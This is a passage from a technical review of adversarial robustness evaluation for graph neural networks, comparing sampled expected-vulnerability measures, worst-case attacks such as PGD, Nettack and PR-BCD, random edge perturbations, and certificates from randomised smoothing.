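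Abbahaddou and colleagues can apply their bound to worst-case attacks, even though Lemma 3.2 fails, because the Lipschitz limit holds for every perturbation, including the ones an attacker would choose. A sampled estimate does not limit the effect of perturbations outside the sample, so it is weaker evidence against a successful attack than a bound of the same value.

The guarantee applies to the size of the output change, so it protects a node's label only if flipping the label requires a change greater than σ.

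The bound explains why GCORN's nearly orthonormal weight matrices might help against attacks, because they keep the product of the spectral norms close to 1. However, the bound on the largest change at any node uses a different norm, the largest row sum of absolute values in the matrix. This norm can be as high as 4 for a matrix with 16 orthonormal columns (16 is the hidden size in most of the paper's experiments), so orthonormality limits this bound but does not make it small.

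### Is the bound tight?

Abbahaddou and colleagues plot the bound and the sampled estimate for Cora against σ, with ε at 0.1 and 100 draws. They conclude that the bound is tight, but the plot can't show this. Where the bound is at most 1, the true vulnerability is zero, and where the bound is above 1, it exceeds any possible probability. The two curves can come close when σ is large, but then both approach zero. Doubling the weights' contribution would double the bound from, say, 0.02 to 0.04, and the curves would still look close.

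The two curves also use different distances. The paper's appendix links the plotted bound to noise rows measured by their L1 length, the sum of the absolute values, while the stated sampling settings use L2 length. On Cora, a uniformly drawn row with an L2 length of 0.1 has an L1 length of about 3, or 30 times the budget in the bound. For the output, the bound limits the change at each node, while the estimate uses the spectral norm of the whole output. If all 2,708 rows change by the same amount in the same direction, the spectral norm is √2708, or about 52, times the change in one row. Finally, the theorem covers only GCN layers, but the paper's models end in a further network, the readout, whose weights would also have to be included in the product.

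Testing a worst-case bound requires attacking the model and measuring how close the largest change comes to Cε. In the linear example, C and ε are both 1, so the bound is 1. The best attack reaches it exactly, so the bound is tight. Random draws typically produce changes of about 0.026, which would make the same bound look nearly 40 times too high.

A useful bound on the probability of random failures would need the average change instead of the largest possible one. In the linear example, the average absolute change is 0.021. Dividing this by a σ of 0.2 bounds the probability of failure at about 11%, whereas Theorem 4.1 gives a bound of 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The 11% bound is still very loose, since the true probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ when changes in both directions count. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) applies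 a similar idea to changes in edges. It takes the distribution of the data into account and contrasts this with earlier worst-case analyses.

### The corresponding bound for edges

Theorem 4.2 gives a bound for changes to the edges. If P is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices, the bound is

γ = P ‖X‖₂ ε (1 + LP) / σ.

The derivation splits the change at each layer into two parts, one inherited from the layer before and one caused by applying a different matrix Ã. The second part depends on the norm of the features, ‖X‖₂, because altering an edge has a larger effect when the features are larger. As with Theorem 4.1, only a value of 1 or less is informative.

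The proof assumes that the weight norms are at least 1, a condition missing from the theorem. Carrying the same two parts through all L layers gives a simpler bound, LP‖X‖₂ε/σ, without this assumption. In both versions, ε limits the change in the normalised matrix Ã, whereas the paper's distance between graphs uses the original matrix A. Anyone applying the theorem must first convert the number of altered edges into a change in Ã.

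A further theorem covers GIN, another GNN architecture, but its bound doesn't shrink to zero as ε does. The proof replaces the changes in neighbouring nodes with a fixed limit on the size of the features, so the bound can stay above 1 even when nothing has changed.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

Other researchers treat the average and the worst case as two ends of a scale. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, require a model to withstand most perturbations instead of all. They argue that training against the worst case can be too conservative and reduce accuracy on clean data too much. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares this approach to control theory, where engineers also often require a system to work with high probability.

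Expected robustness at level γ is a similar requirement, since it allows a share γ of the perturbations to cause failures. The linear classifier would easily meet it. Robey and colleagues present their framework as a compromise between the two extremes. That description fits expected robustness more accurately than the one in Lemma 3.2.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, define a whole family of measures. Abbahaddou and colleagues cite this work for the advantages and pitfalls of moving from the worst case to the average. Let ℓ(δ) be the model's loss when the input changes by δ, and let δ follow a chosen distribution. For any q of at least 1, the measure is

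(E[ℓ(δ)^q])^(1/q).

When q is 1, the measure is the average loss under random perturbations. As q grows, large losses count for more, and in the limit the measure equals the maximum loss in the perturbation set. The measure never falls as q increases, so a low average loss doesn't rule out a high maximum loss.

Suppose the loss is 10 for a small share p of the perturbations and zero for the rest. The measure is then 10 × p^(1/q).

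| q | p = 1% | p = 10⁻¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹³ |
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.7 |
| Limit | 10 | 10 |

Expected vulnerability corresponds to q = 1 with a loss of 1 for each failure and 0 otherwise. With that loss, a higher q adds no information because it only raises the same probability to the power 1/q. The scale is therefore useful only if the loss also reflects how bad each failure is.

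### Estimating the intermediate measures

The obvious estimator draws m random perturbations, averages the q-th power of the loss ℓ, and takes the q-th root. The result can't exceed the largest loss among the draws, so for large q it is much too low unless at least one draw lands in a harmful region.

Rice and colleagues instead use path sampling, which moves gradually from random draws towards harmful ones. They choose m exponents t, evenly spaced from 0 to q. For each exponent they draw one perturbation with a probability density proportional to ℓ(δ)^t μ(δ), where μ is the original density. At t = 0 this is an ordinary random draw, and as t rises, perturbations with a high loss become more likely. The estimate is the geometric mean of the m losses,

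(ℓ(δ₁) × ℓ(δ₂) × … × ℓ(δₘ))^(1/m).

To see why this works, let z(t) be the average of ℓ^t under μ. Then the measure is z(q)^(1/q). The slope of ln z(t) at any t is the average of ln ℓ under the reweighted distribution, and ln z(0) is zero. Integrating the slope from 0 to q and dividing by q therefore gives the logarithm of the measure, and the average of ln ℓ over the m draws approximates this value.

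Drawing from the reweighted distributions is the difficult part. Rice and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that moves a perturbation through the set using gradients and some randomness. At high q the sampler behaves rather like a noisy gradient attack and has some of the same weaknesses, because a defence that blocks gradients could make its results misleading too.

The experiment tested the measures on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3. The columns for q above 1 use path sampling, and the last column shows the loss after a PGD attack.

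| Training method | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.043 | 0.160 | 1.420 | 4.456 | 11.649 |
| With random noise | 0.032 | 0.088 | 0.692 | 2.133 | 7.363 |
| With PGD attacks | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.270 |

The model trained with random noise has the lowest average loss of the three. Under attack, however, its loss is 27 times that of the model trained with PGD, and the PGD-trained model already has the lower loss of the two at q = 10.

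Plain random sampling hides much of this difference. For the standard model at q = 1,000, it gave a loss of 0.268 after 2,000 draws, compared with 4.456 for path sampling. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, it gave nearly equal losses for the noise-trained and PGD-trained models at q = 1,000 (0.756 and 0.761), while path sampling gave 3.140 and 0.796.

Even at q = 1,000, the path-sampling estimates remain well below the losses under attack, probably because the input has so many dimensions. If the input has 1,433 features and the loss is high only in a ball with half the radius of the perturbation set, the measure at q = 1,000 is 37% of the largest loss. Changing all 2,708 rows of Cora at once involves 3.9 million numbers. If the loss is high only when every row's change lies in a ball of half the radius, q would have to be in the millions to bring the measure close to the maximum.

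The gap between random sampling and an attack should be smaller with fewer dimensions, and another experiment by Rice and colleagues fits this expectation. They let CIFAR-10 images change only by flipping, rotation, scaling and cropping, which a handful of numbers can describe. For a standard model, the average loss was 0.450 and the largest loss they found was 5.625. Plain random sampling at q = 1,000 gave 3.865, or 69% of the largest loss. The corresponding share was 2% in the MNIST experiment, where every pixel could change separately.

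## Do the two measures agree on the same models?

Abbahaddou and colleagues seem to be the only researchers to have published both measures for the same models. They estimated expected vulnerability for their own defence, GCORN, and several other GNNs, and measured the models' accuracy under attacks on the node features. GCORN did best on both measures on most of their datasets. However, half of the attacks were random noise, and the two measures used different budgets, so the results are weaker evidence about the worst case than they appear to be.

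### How GCORN works

GCORN is designed to stop a GCN's layers from magnifying small changes. It replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one whose columns are almost orthonormal, meaning that they have length close to 1 and are nearly at right angles to each other.

To find this matrix, GCORN uses an iterative algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971. In its simplest form, each step computes

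Ŵ ← ½ Ŵ (3I − ŴᵀŴ),

starting from Ŵ = W, where I is the identity matrix. A matrix stretches vectors by different factors in different directions, and one step turns a factor s into s(3 − s²)/2. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. A factor of 0.1 rises more slowly and reaches only 0.33 after three steps. If W is first scaled so that no factor exceeds 1, none will exceed 1 afterwards. A few steps may therefore leave the columns some way from orthonormal, but the matrix still doesn't magnify anything.

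GCORN performs these steps each time it processes the graph during training, so the weights adapt to them. Abbahaddou and colleagues preferred this to adding a penalty, as Parseval regularisation does, and found the strength of such a penalty tricky to tune. On Cora, GCORN took 4.8 seconds to train and had a clean accuracy of 78.8%, compared with 2.8 seconds and 79.2% for a plain GCN.

### The models and the attacks

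The baselines were a plain GCN and the defences RobustGCN, Parseval regularisation, GCN-k and AirGNN. When GCN-k mixes the nodes' features, it also uses a measure of how similar those features are. AirGNN adapts how much of its own features each node keeps. These five models and GCORN all had two layers, followed by a small readout network. Abbahaddou and colleagues tuned GCORN's number of iterations and the Parseval penalty for each dataset, but they describe no similar tuning for the other defences.

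They used five datasets: the citation graphs Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed; CS, a co-authorship network of computer scientists; and OGBN-Arxiv. Their version of OGBN-Arxiv has 31,971 nodes, less than a fifth of the full graph. They report repeating each experiment ten times.

The attacks changed the features in three ways. The first added standard Gaussian noise multiplied by a scale, ψ. The second was PGD, with full access to the model and a "perturbation rate" of 15%. The third was Nettack, aimed at 40 correctly classified nodes. These are the accuracies on Cora:

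| Model | Noise, ψ = 0.5 | Noise, ψ = 1 | PGD | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 68.4% | 41.7% | 54.1% | 60.9% |
| GCN-k | 69.2% | 46.3% | 58.3% | 64.2% |
| RobustGCN | 71.6% | 52.8% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| AirGNN | 73.5% | 53.7% | 68.2% | 66.7% |
| Parseval regularisation | 72.9% | 55.3% | 68.6% | 67.5% |
| GCORN | 77.1% | 57.6% | 71.1% | 68.3% |

GCORN has the highest accuracy in every column, and in 18 of the 20 combinations of dataset and attack. Both exceptions are under Nettack, where RobustGCN is more accurate on PubMed and AirGNN is more accurate on OGBN-Arxiv. Orthonormal weights also helped GIN, the other architecture the paper studies, raising its accuracy on CiteSeer under PGD from 44.1% to 58.3%.

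Some of GCORN's leads are small enough to be due to chance. On OGBN-Arxiv, it beats the next-best model by 0.5 to 0.9 points under noise and PGD, which is about one standard error of the difference.

The Nettack results are even less precise, because each run tests 40 nodes and one prediction changes accuracy by 2.5 points. They also seem to come from fewer runs than the others. In 29 of the 30 Nettack entries, the mean and standard deviation match values that three runs on 40 nodes could produce, to within 0.1. Ten runs would be very unlikely to give this pattern. If there were three runs, GCORN made 82 correct predictions out of 120 on Cora and Parseval regularisation made 81, and in the two cases where GCORN lost, the difference was also a single prediction.

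### What the sampled estimates show

Abbahaddou and colleagues plot their estimates of expected vulnerability but don't tabulate the values. They say GCORN has the lowest vulnerability on Cora, OGBN-Arxiv, CiteSeer and PubMed. GCORN also has the highest accuracy on these four datasets under noise and PGD, so the two measures agree on the best model. The paper doesn't discuss the order of the other five models.

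CS may be an exception to the agreement between the two measures. The paper plots vulnerability estimates for CS, CiteSeer and PubMed, but its text describes GCORN as the least vulnerable model only for CiteSeer and PubMed. This suggests that another model did as well or better on CS, yet GCORN leads all four attack tests there by 1.6 to 2.6 points.

Less confident outputs could also explain some of GCORN's low expected vulnerability. Accuracy under noise avoids this problem because it depends only on the predicted labels. On Cora, noise with ψ at 0.5 lowered the GCN's accuracy by 10.8 points and GCORN's by only 1.7. GCORN's predictions are therefore more stable under noise, although confidence may still account for part of the difference in vulnerability.

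### Half of the tests are not worst-case tests

The paper reports the attacked accuracies under the heading "Worst-Case Adversarial Evaluation", but Gaussian noise is an average-case test because it doesn't search for harmful changes. It is similar to expected vulnerability, whose sampled changes on Cora look much like Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about ε/√K in each entry, where K is the number of features. Of GCORN's 18 wins, 10 are under noise, so only the 8 wins under PGD and Nettack are evidence about attacks that search for harmful changes.

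Even the two average-case tests used noise of different sizes. Abbahaddou and colleagues fixed ε at 10 on every dataset when they measured expected vulnerability, while ψ fixes the noise in each entry. The table converts each setting into the other's units.

| Dataset | Features | ψ equivalent to ε = 10 | Length of each node's noise at ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1,433 | 0.26 | 19 |
| CiteSeer | 3,703 | 0.16 | 30 |
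| PubMed | 500 | 0.45 | 11 |
| CS | 6,805 | 0.12 | 41 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 128 | 0.88 | 5.7 |

On CS, the noise in the vulnerability estimate had only a quarter of the scale of the milder accuracy test. If it was too weak to separate the models, this could explain why GCORN doesn't stand out there. On OGBN-Arxiv, the vulnerability estimate used stronger noise than the milder test. (These conversions take the paper's definition of ψ literally, although its experiments don't seem to use ψ consistently.)

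The PGD budget is harder to convert because the paper doesn't say what the 15% is a share of. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was higher under PGD than under noise with ψ = 1. The undefended GCN on Cora, for example, kept 54.1% accuracy under PGD and 41.7% under noise. Random noise isn't more damaging than a gradient attack of the same size, so the noise was probably much larger. These figures therefore can't show how far worst-case accuracy falls below average accuracy within one perturbation set.

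### Do noise and attacks put the models in the same order?

The budgets differ, but we can compare the rankings. The table below gives rank correlations calculated from the published accuracies of the six models. A value of 1 means two tests give the same ranking, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

| Dataset | ψ = 0.5 and PGD | ψ = 1 and PGD | ψ = 0.5 and Nettack | ψ = 1 and Nettack |
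|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| CiteSeer | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| PubMed | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| CS | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.29 | −0.14 |

Noise and PGD mostly rank the models similarly. Nettack's rankings agree less with those from noise, which is unsurprising because some of them depend on a single prediction. Nettack also targets chosen nodes, while noise and PGD act on the whole graph.

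Part of the agreement may come from clean accuracy, since a model that starts with more correct predictions tends to have more left after any attack. This probably happened on OGBN-Arxiv, where the GCN's accuracy is 68.2% and 66.4% under the two noise levels and 67.5% under PGD, so none of these tests seems to lower it much. GCN-k's accuracy is only 52.8% under the milder noise. Its clean accuracy was probably low too, but the table lists only accuracies under attack, so it can't confirm this.

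There is also a mathematical reason to expect some agreement. In the linear classifier from the previous section, a larger margin protects a paper against both random noise and attacks. So if two linear classifiers have weight vectors of the same length, the two measures can't rank them in opposite orders for the same paper.

With more than one paper, they can. Suppose two such classifiers, P and Q, each label 100 papers correctly, using only each paper's own features. The budget is 1, and the attacker may change every paper.

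| | Margins | Labels flipped by a random draw, on average | Labels flipped by the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier P | 0.02 for 50 papers, 1.10 for the other 50 | 11 | 50 |
| Classifier Q | 0.20 for all 100 papers | almost 0 | 100 |

Q makes almost no errors under random sampling, but an attacker can flip all its labels. P makes more errors under random sampling but keeps half its accuracy in the worst case. Random sampling mostly detects papers with very small margins, while the attack affects every paper with a margin below the budget.

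The training method can also reverse rankings, as it did for the noise-trained and PGD-trained image models of Rice and colleagues. None of the six GNNs here was trained on attacked features. Adding one that was would be a harder test of whether the two measures agree.

### Graph classification gives a different picture

Abbahaddou and colleagues also tested GCORN on graph classification, in which the model gives one label to a whole graph. They used three collections of proteins and chemical compounds. On all three, they describe the expected vulnerabilities of GCORN and two baselines as nearly identical. The plain GCN is presumably one of the baselines, since it is the model they compare with GCORN on accuracy:

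| Test | PROTEINS: GCN / GCORN | D&D: GCN / GCORN | NCI1: GCN / GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.4% / 74.1% | 75.8% / 76.4% | 75.7% / 74.8% |
| Noise, ψ = 0.5 | 66.7% / 71.7% | 70.9% / 75.1% | 67.1% / 71.8% |
| PGD | 56.7% / 65.4% | 61.8% / 68.6% | 54.9% / 62.4% |

GCORN leads in accuracy by 6.8 to 8.7 points under PGD and by 4.2 to 5.0 points under random noise, but the estimate of expected vulnerability shows neither lead. The difference between average-case and worst-case measures can't fully explain this, because random noise is also an average-case test.

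The scaling of the output distance is one possible cause. Abbahaddou and colleagues derive their divisor, 2√N, for a model that outputs one row of probabilities per node, but a graph classifier outputs a single row for the whole graph. A complete change of mind between two classes alters that row by √2, however many nodes the graph has. The average graph in D&D has 284 nodes, so if they applied the rule as written, the largest possible distance for such a graph would be

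√2 / (2√284) ≈ 0.042.

The corresponding limits are about 0.11 for PROTEINS and 0.13 for NCI1. At any σ above the limit, every model would have a vulnerability of zero on a graph of that size, so the curves would coincide over most of the range from 0 to 1. The code would show whether this happened. If it did, the near-identical values don't measure how robust the models are, and the apparent conflict with PGD would disappear after a correct rescaling.

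### Later tests of GCORN

A trained GCORN is a GCN with fixed weight matrices, so nothing in its design should block the gradients that PGD needs. This makes the PGD results more credible than results from attacks transferred from another model. They still come from one kind of attack at one budget, and no adaptive attack on GCORN's features seems to have been published since. Few researchers test feature changes. They had considered them for only one of the seven defences re-evaluated in 2022. Abbahaddou's doctoral thesis repeats the GCORN study without adding an independent test.

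The largest independent test so far is the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which mainly tests changes to edges. With five edge changes, its attacks flipped GCORN's predictions for 34.88% of target nodes, up from 21.10% with one. Nettack was the most effective attack on GCORN and the simple baseline came second, so the other gradient attacks may have missed more damaging changes. The benchmark also excludes attacks tailored to GCORN, so these rates don't show how it would do against one. Ngo and colleagues ran feature attacks too, and on citation graphs Nettack was again the strongest.

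*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* introduces SepAttack, a feature attack that is stronger than Nettack and an older method, IG-Attack, in tests on a two-layer GCN. As in the GCORN study, the targets are 40 correctly classified nodes per dataset. SepAttack has the highest success rate in all 20 comparisons, which cover two datasets, five budgets, and both direct attacks on the target and indirect attacks through other nodes. In one direct setting, it succeeds on 13.0% to 23.0% of the targets, depending on the budget, and takes 5 milliseconds. Direct attacks with IG-Attack take minutes and never succeed on more than 13.0%.

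SepAttack's results suggest that the Nettack accuracies in the GCORN study are loose upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, at least for the plain GCN. Running SepAttack on all six models, with the same budget for the attack and the random draws, would better test whether GCORN's lead under random sampling also holds in the worst case.

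## Can random sampling measure robustness to changed edges?

Abbahaddou and colleagues say that researchers can also estimate expected vulnerability for changed edges, but they provide a sampler only for features. Random edge changes are easy to draw, but the obvious choice, a uniform distribution, tests a narrow kind of change. It adds several hundred edges across the graph and deletes almost none. Testing other changes requires a different distribution, and published studies have used several.

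### What a uniform draw does to Cora

Suppose the perturbation set contains every graph that differs from Cora in at most 520 pairs of nodes, a tenth of its 5,208 edges. Flipping a pair adds an edge if there is none and deletes the edge if there is one. Only 0.14% of Cora's 3,665,278 pairs have an edge, so a random flip almost always adds one. On average, 520 random flips add 519.3 edges and delete 0.7, and 48% of such draws delete no edges.

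Only about one draw in 7,000 makes fewer than the 520 flips the budget allows, because there are about 7,000 times as many ways to choose 520 pairs as to choose 519. Feature noise has the same problem, since almost every sample has the maximum length.

The 520 flips are also spread thinly. They have 1,040 ends across 2,708 nodes, or 0.38 per node, so 68% of nodes keep exactly the edges they had. A two-layer GCN also uses the edges of a node's neighbours, and a node with four neighbours has an average of 1.9 flips at itself or one of them. An attacker could use all 520 flips on one node, whereas in random sampling a given node receives five or more in about one draw in 20,000, and ten or more in about one in 70 billion.

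Random draws rarely include even small attacks. Suppose a node's predicted label changes if the node gains an edge to any one of 100 particular nodes. About 1.4% of draws include such an edge. If the change requires two of these edges, one draw in 10,000 includes enough of them, and if it requires three, about one in 2 million does.

These figures assume that the budget counts flips, as it does for the structural attacks in the 2024 paper. Under the paper's formal distance, any number of flips counts as one if no two of them share a node. With a budget of one, a uniform draw would therefore flip about 1,330 pairs of nodes, a number equal to a quarter of Cora's edge count, and could never change two edges at the same node.

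### Which random changes should researchers draw?

There are at least four alternatives to the uniform draw, and each estimates something different.

| How to draw the flips | What the result estimates |
|---|---|
| Separate rates for additions and deletions | The effect of false and missing links |
| Only pairs that include a chosen node | The effect of careless tampering with that node |
| Endpoints in proportion to their number of edges | The effect of false links that favour well-connected nodes |
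| Deletions within classes, additions between classes | The effect of a crude attacker who knows the labels |

With separate rates, each existing edge disappears with one probability and each missing edge appears with another. On Cora, rates of 5% and 0.007% would give an average of about 260 deletions and 260 additions. Some certificates also use random flips with two rates. *Node Feature Kernels Increase Graph Convolutional Network Robustness* (2021) varies the two rates separately and together on artificial graphs. In some applications, only deletions make sense. *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks to Stochastic Perturbations* (Gao, Isufi and Ribeiro, 2021) studies networks that lose links at random, such as robot swarms. It proves that the expected change in a GNN's output is at most proportional to the probability of losing a link. *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural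 Networks through the lens of small perturbation* (2023) allows a different probability for each edge. Its bound adds up these probabilities, each weighted by how much that edge matters, so engineers can use what they know about which links are unreliable.

Sampling only pairs that include a chosen node concentrates the changes on that node, but most of them are still additions. If a node has four edges and we flip four of its 2,707 possible pairs at random, the chance of deleting at least one edge is 0.6%. *Node Copying for Protection Against Graph Neural Network Topology Attacks* (2020) avoids this by removing a fixed share of the node's edges and adding the same number of new edges to nodes of other classes.

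Choosing both endpoints of each added edge in proportion to degree, the number of edges a node has, changes which nodes are affected most. Under the uniform draw, a node with one edge and a node with 50 each gain 0.38 edges on average, which is a large change for the first and a trivial one for the second. With this weighting, the first gains about 0.1 edges and the second about 5. Random deletions already follow this pattern, because a node with more edges loses more of them on average.

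DICE is the usual way to flip edges based on node labels, although its details vary. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes choosing randomly between adding and removing an edge at each step, while *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) uses 60% of the budget for additions. In a version of Cora with 5,069 edges, Jin and colleagues count 251 additions and 255 deletions at a 10% budget.

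DICE is less different from a uniform draw than it looks, because most pairs of nodes in Cora belong to different classes, so most random additions also join different classes. The table shows how 520 flips change the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. It starts from the 81% given for Cora in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and assumes seven classes of equal size.

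| Type of draw | Edges added | Edges deleted | Same-class edges afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 519 | 1 | 75% |
| Equal additions and deletions, ignoring labels | 260 | 260 | 78% |
| DICE, equal additions and deletions | 260 | 260 | 76% |
| DICE, 60% additions | 312 | 208 | 75% |

By this measure, DICE does about as much damage as a uniform draw, so it is a reasonable substitute in the comparisons below, even though it uses labels.

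The location of the changed edges can matter as well. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) compares two versions of DICE as poisoning attacks on Cora. One flips edges anywhere, and the other places every flip within or next to the training set. The two do similar damage at low budgets, but at a budget of 50% of the edges, the second causes a misclassification rate 56.05% higher than the first.

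### A procedure that gives each node a flip probability

The following procedure uses separate rates and keeps the result for each node. It needs a trained model, a set of test nodes and a number of draws, L.

1. Run the model on the clean graph and save the predicted label of every test node.
2. Choose the number of deletions and additions, for example 260 of each on Cora.
3. Pick the deletions at random from the list of edges, without repeats.
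4. For each addition, pick two different nodes at random. If they had an edge in the clean graph, or if this draw has already used the pair, pick again.
5. Recompute the normalised matrix Ã, run the model on the altered graph, and record which test nodes have a new label.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are L draws. A node's flip probability is the share of draws in which its label changed.

On Cora, 1,000 draws would take about ten seconds at the speed of Abbahaddou and colleagues' GCN training, excluding the time to build the graphs. For a node with a flip probability of 5%, the estimate from these draws would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The average flip probability over all test nodes is the expected share of labels that change. The standard error of this average has to be calculated from the spread between draws, because neighbouring nodes often flip together and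 so aren't independent observations.

The same draws can show how a node responds when its own edges change, if the flip probability is calculated only from the draws that change them. With 260 additions and 260 deletions, a node with four edges gains or loses at least one in about a third of the draws.

To measure robustness to concentrated changes, a researcher would make all the edge flips at one test node at a time, setting the numbers of additions and deletions separately. This takes longer because each draw tests only one node. A thousand draws for each of 1,000 nodes would take about two and a half hours at the same speed.

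### Experiments with random edge changes

Yang and colleagues test their method, PerturbEmbedding, against both random and adversarial edge changes. It adds noise to a GNN's hidden layers during training. They use a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The random test adds edges to Citeseer and Chameleon, up to 30% of the original number. The adversarial tests use Metattack and PGD with a 5% budget on Cora, Citeseer and Chameleon. Yang and colleagues report that training with random noise helped at every rate of random additions, and that PerturbEmbedding did best. But they show the results only as plots and test the attacks at only one budget, so the study doesn't establish how much worse an attack is than random changes of the same size.

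Many other studies include only random changes, and they define "random" differently. The random attack in *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) only adds edges, from 10% to 100% of the original number. *Robust Graph Neural Network based on Graph Denoising* (2023) rewires existing edges, keeping their number constant. *EvenNet* (2022) adds and deletes edges with equal probability in both training and test graphs. It finds that all the models it tests, which are spectral GNNs, are quite robust to these changes on Cora and Citeseer. In *Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment via Alternating Optimization for Graph Learning* (2026), deleting half of Citeseer's edges at test time leaves a GCN with 57.0% accuracy and a GAT with 59.5%. A uniform draw with the same budget would delete almost no edges.

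The effect of random edges also depends on the task. *How Robust Are Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noise?* (2019) trains GIN to recognise nodes by their position in the graph's structure. Adding random edges sharply lowers accuracy, even if they only join nodes that were already near each other. In Cora, the words in each paper also help to classify it, which may explain why random edges do less harm there.

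### How far apart are random changes and attacks?

The clearest comparison comes from *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, which introduced PR-BCD. It tests DICE and PR-BCD with the same budgets on five graphs, the largest of which, Products, has 2.4 million nodes. These are the accuracies of an undefended GCN when each method may change 10% of the edges:

| Dataset | Clean | DICE | PR-BCD |
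|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 82.7% | 80.9% | 64.5% |
| Citeseer | 71.6% | 70.2% | 56.8% |
| PubMed | 78.1% | 75.1% | 62.0% |
| OGB-Arxiv | 70.6% | 67.1% | 23.5% |
| Products | 75.1% | 68.8% | 46.5% |

DICE lowers accuracy by 1.4 to 6.3 points and PR-BCD by 14.8 to 47.1. On OGB-Arxiv, PR-BCD lowers it 13 times as much as DICE. The gap between DICE and the worst case is probably larger, because PR-BCD isn't the strongest possible attack. In a test by Akhondzadeh and colleagues with a budget of 5%, a GCN had 66.5% accuracy under PR-BCD and 53.0% under their own attack.

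Random changes also show little about which defence is better. On Cora ML, the undefended GCN has 80.9% accuracy under DICE, and Soft-Median-GDC, a defence that gives less weight to unusual neighbours, has 81.3%. The difference grows from 0.4 to 5.5 points when PR-BCD attacks each model directly, which leaves the GCN at 63.5% and Soft-Median-GDC at 69.0%.

Two models can rank in opposite orders under DICE and PR-BCD. On Cora ML, GAT has 72.5% accuracy under DICE, far below the GCN's 80.9%, but 67.7% under PR-BCD, above the GCN's 64.5%. However, the PR-BCD attack was optimised against a GCN and then transferred to GAT. An attack designed for GAT might put it last on both tests.

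Random edge flips do much more harm when they are concentrated on one node. On Products, with a budget of as many changes as the target node had edges, DICE changed 46.7% of the GCN's predictions for individual target nodes and PR-BCD changed 99.2%. With a quarter of that budget, they changed 23.3% and 95.0%. Random sampling around a node can therefore detect some of the fragility that scattered flips miss, but much less than an attack does.

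Running random flips alongside an attack also takes little compute and can show that the attack's search has failed. In the 2024 paper by Abbahaddou and colleagues, the undefended GCN keeps more accuracy on CiteSeer under PGD (67.8%) than under DICE (64.1%) at the same budget, and the same is true on Cora. PGD must therefore have missed changes to both graphs that would have lowered accuracy further.

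## Which attack-independent measures cover the worst case?

Neither an attack nor a random sample can rule out a harmful graph that it missed. A certificate can, because it proves that no graph in the perturbation set changes a given node's predicted label. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate. These nodes stay correct whatever the attacker does within the budget, so

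certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Lai and colleagues built a certified classifier that labels 75.2% of the test nodes in Cora-ML correctly. For 71.3% of the test nodes, the label is correct and adding up to 20 edges cannot change it, so worst-case accuracy under that budget is at least 71.3%. It is at most 75.2%, because the perturbation set includes the clean graph. If an attack with the same budget lowered accuracy to 73%, the upper bound would fall to 73%.

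A wide range can mean that the attack or the proof is too weak. It can also arise because certificates treat each node separately. Suppose an attacker may flip one edge, and each of two nodes has a different edge that would change its label. Neither node can be certified, so certified accuracy is zero, but the attacker can change only one label, so worst-case accuracy is 50%. Even a perfect method for certifying single nodes therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case accuracy of the whole test set.

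### Turning a majority vote into a radius

The most common way to obtain certificates is randomised smoothing, which also relies on random draws. It starts with an ordinary classifier, such as a GCN, and builds a new one around it:

1. Make thousands of noisy copies of the input.
2. Run the ordinary classifier on each copy.
3. Return the label that wins the most votes.

For continuous inputs, such as images, the noise is usually Gaussian. Let s be its standard deviation in each entry, p_A the winning label's share of the votes and p_B the runner-up's share. As Lai and colleagues set out, no change with an L2 length below

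R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the majority label. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If the winning label gets a share of 0.99, the runner-up gets at most 0.01. With s = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) = 1.16.

The formula works because noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but many of the same copies remain likely. A label with share p before the move must keep a share of at least

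Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s)

afterwards. In the example, a move of length 1 can reduce the share from 0.99 to 0.63 at worst, so the label still has a majority. At a length of 1.16 the share could fall to 0.50, and the guarantee ends.

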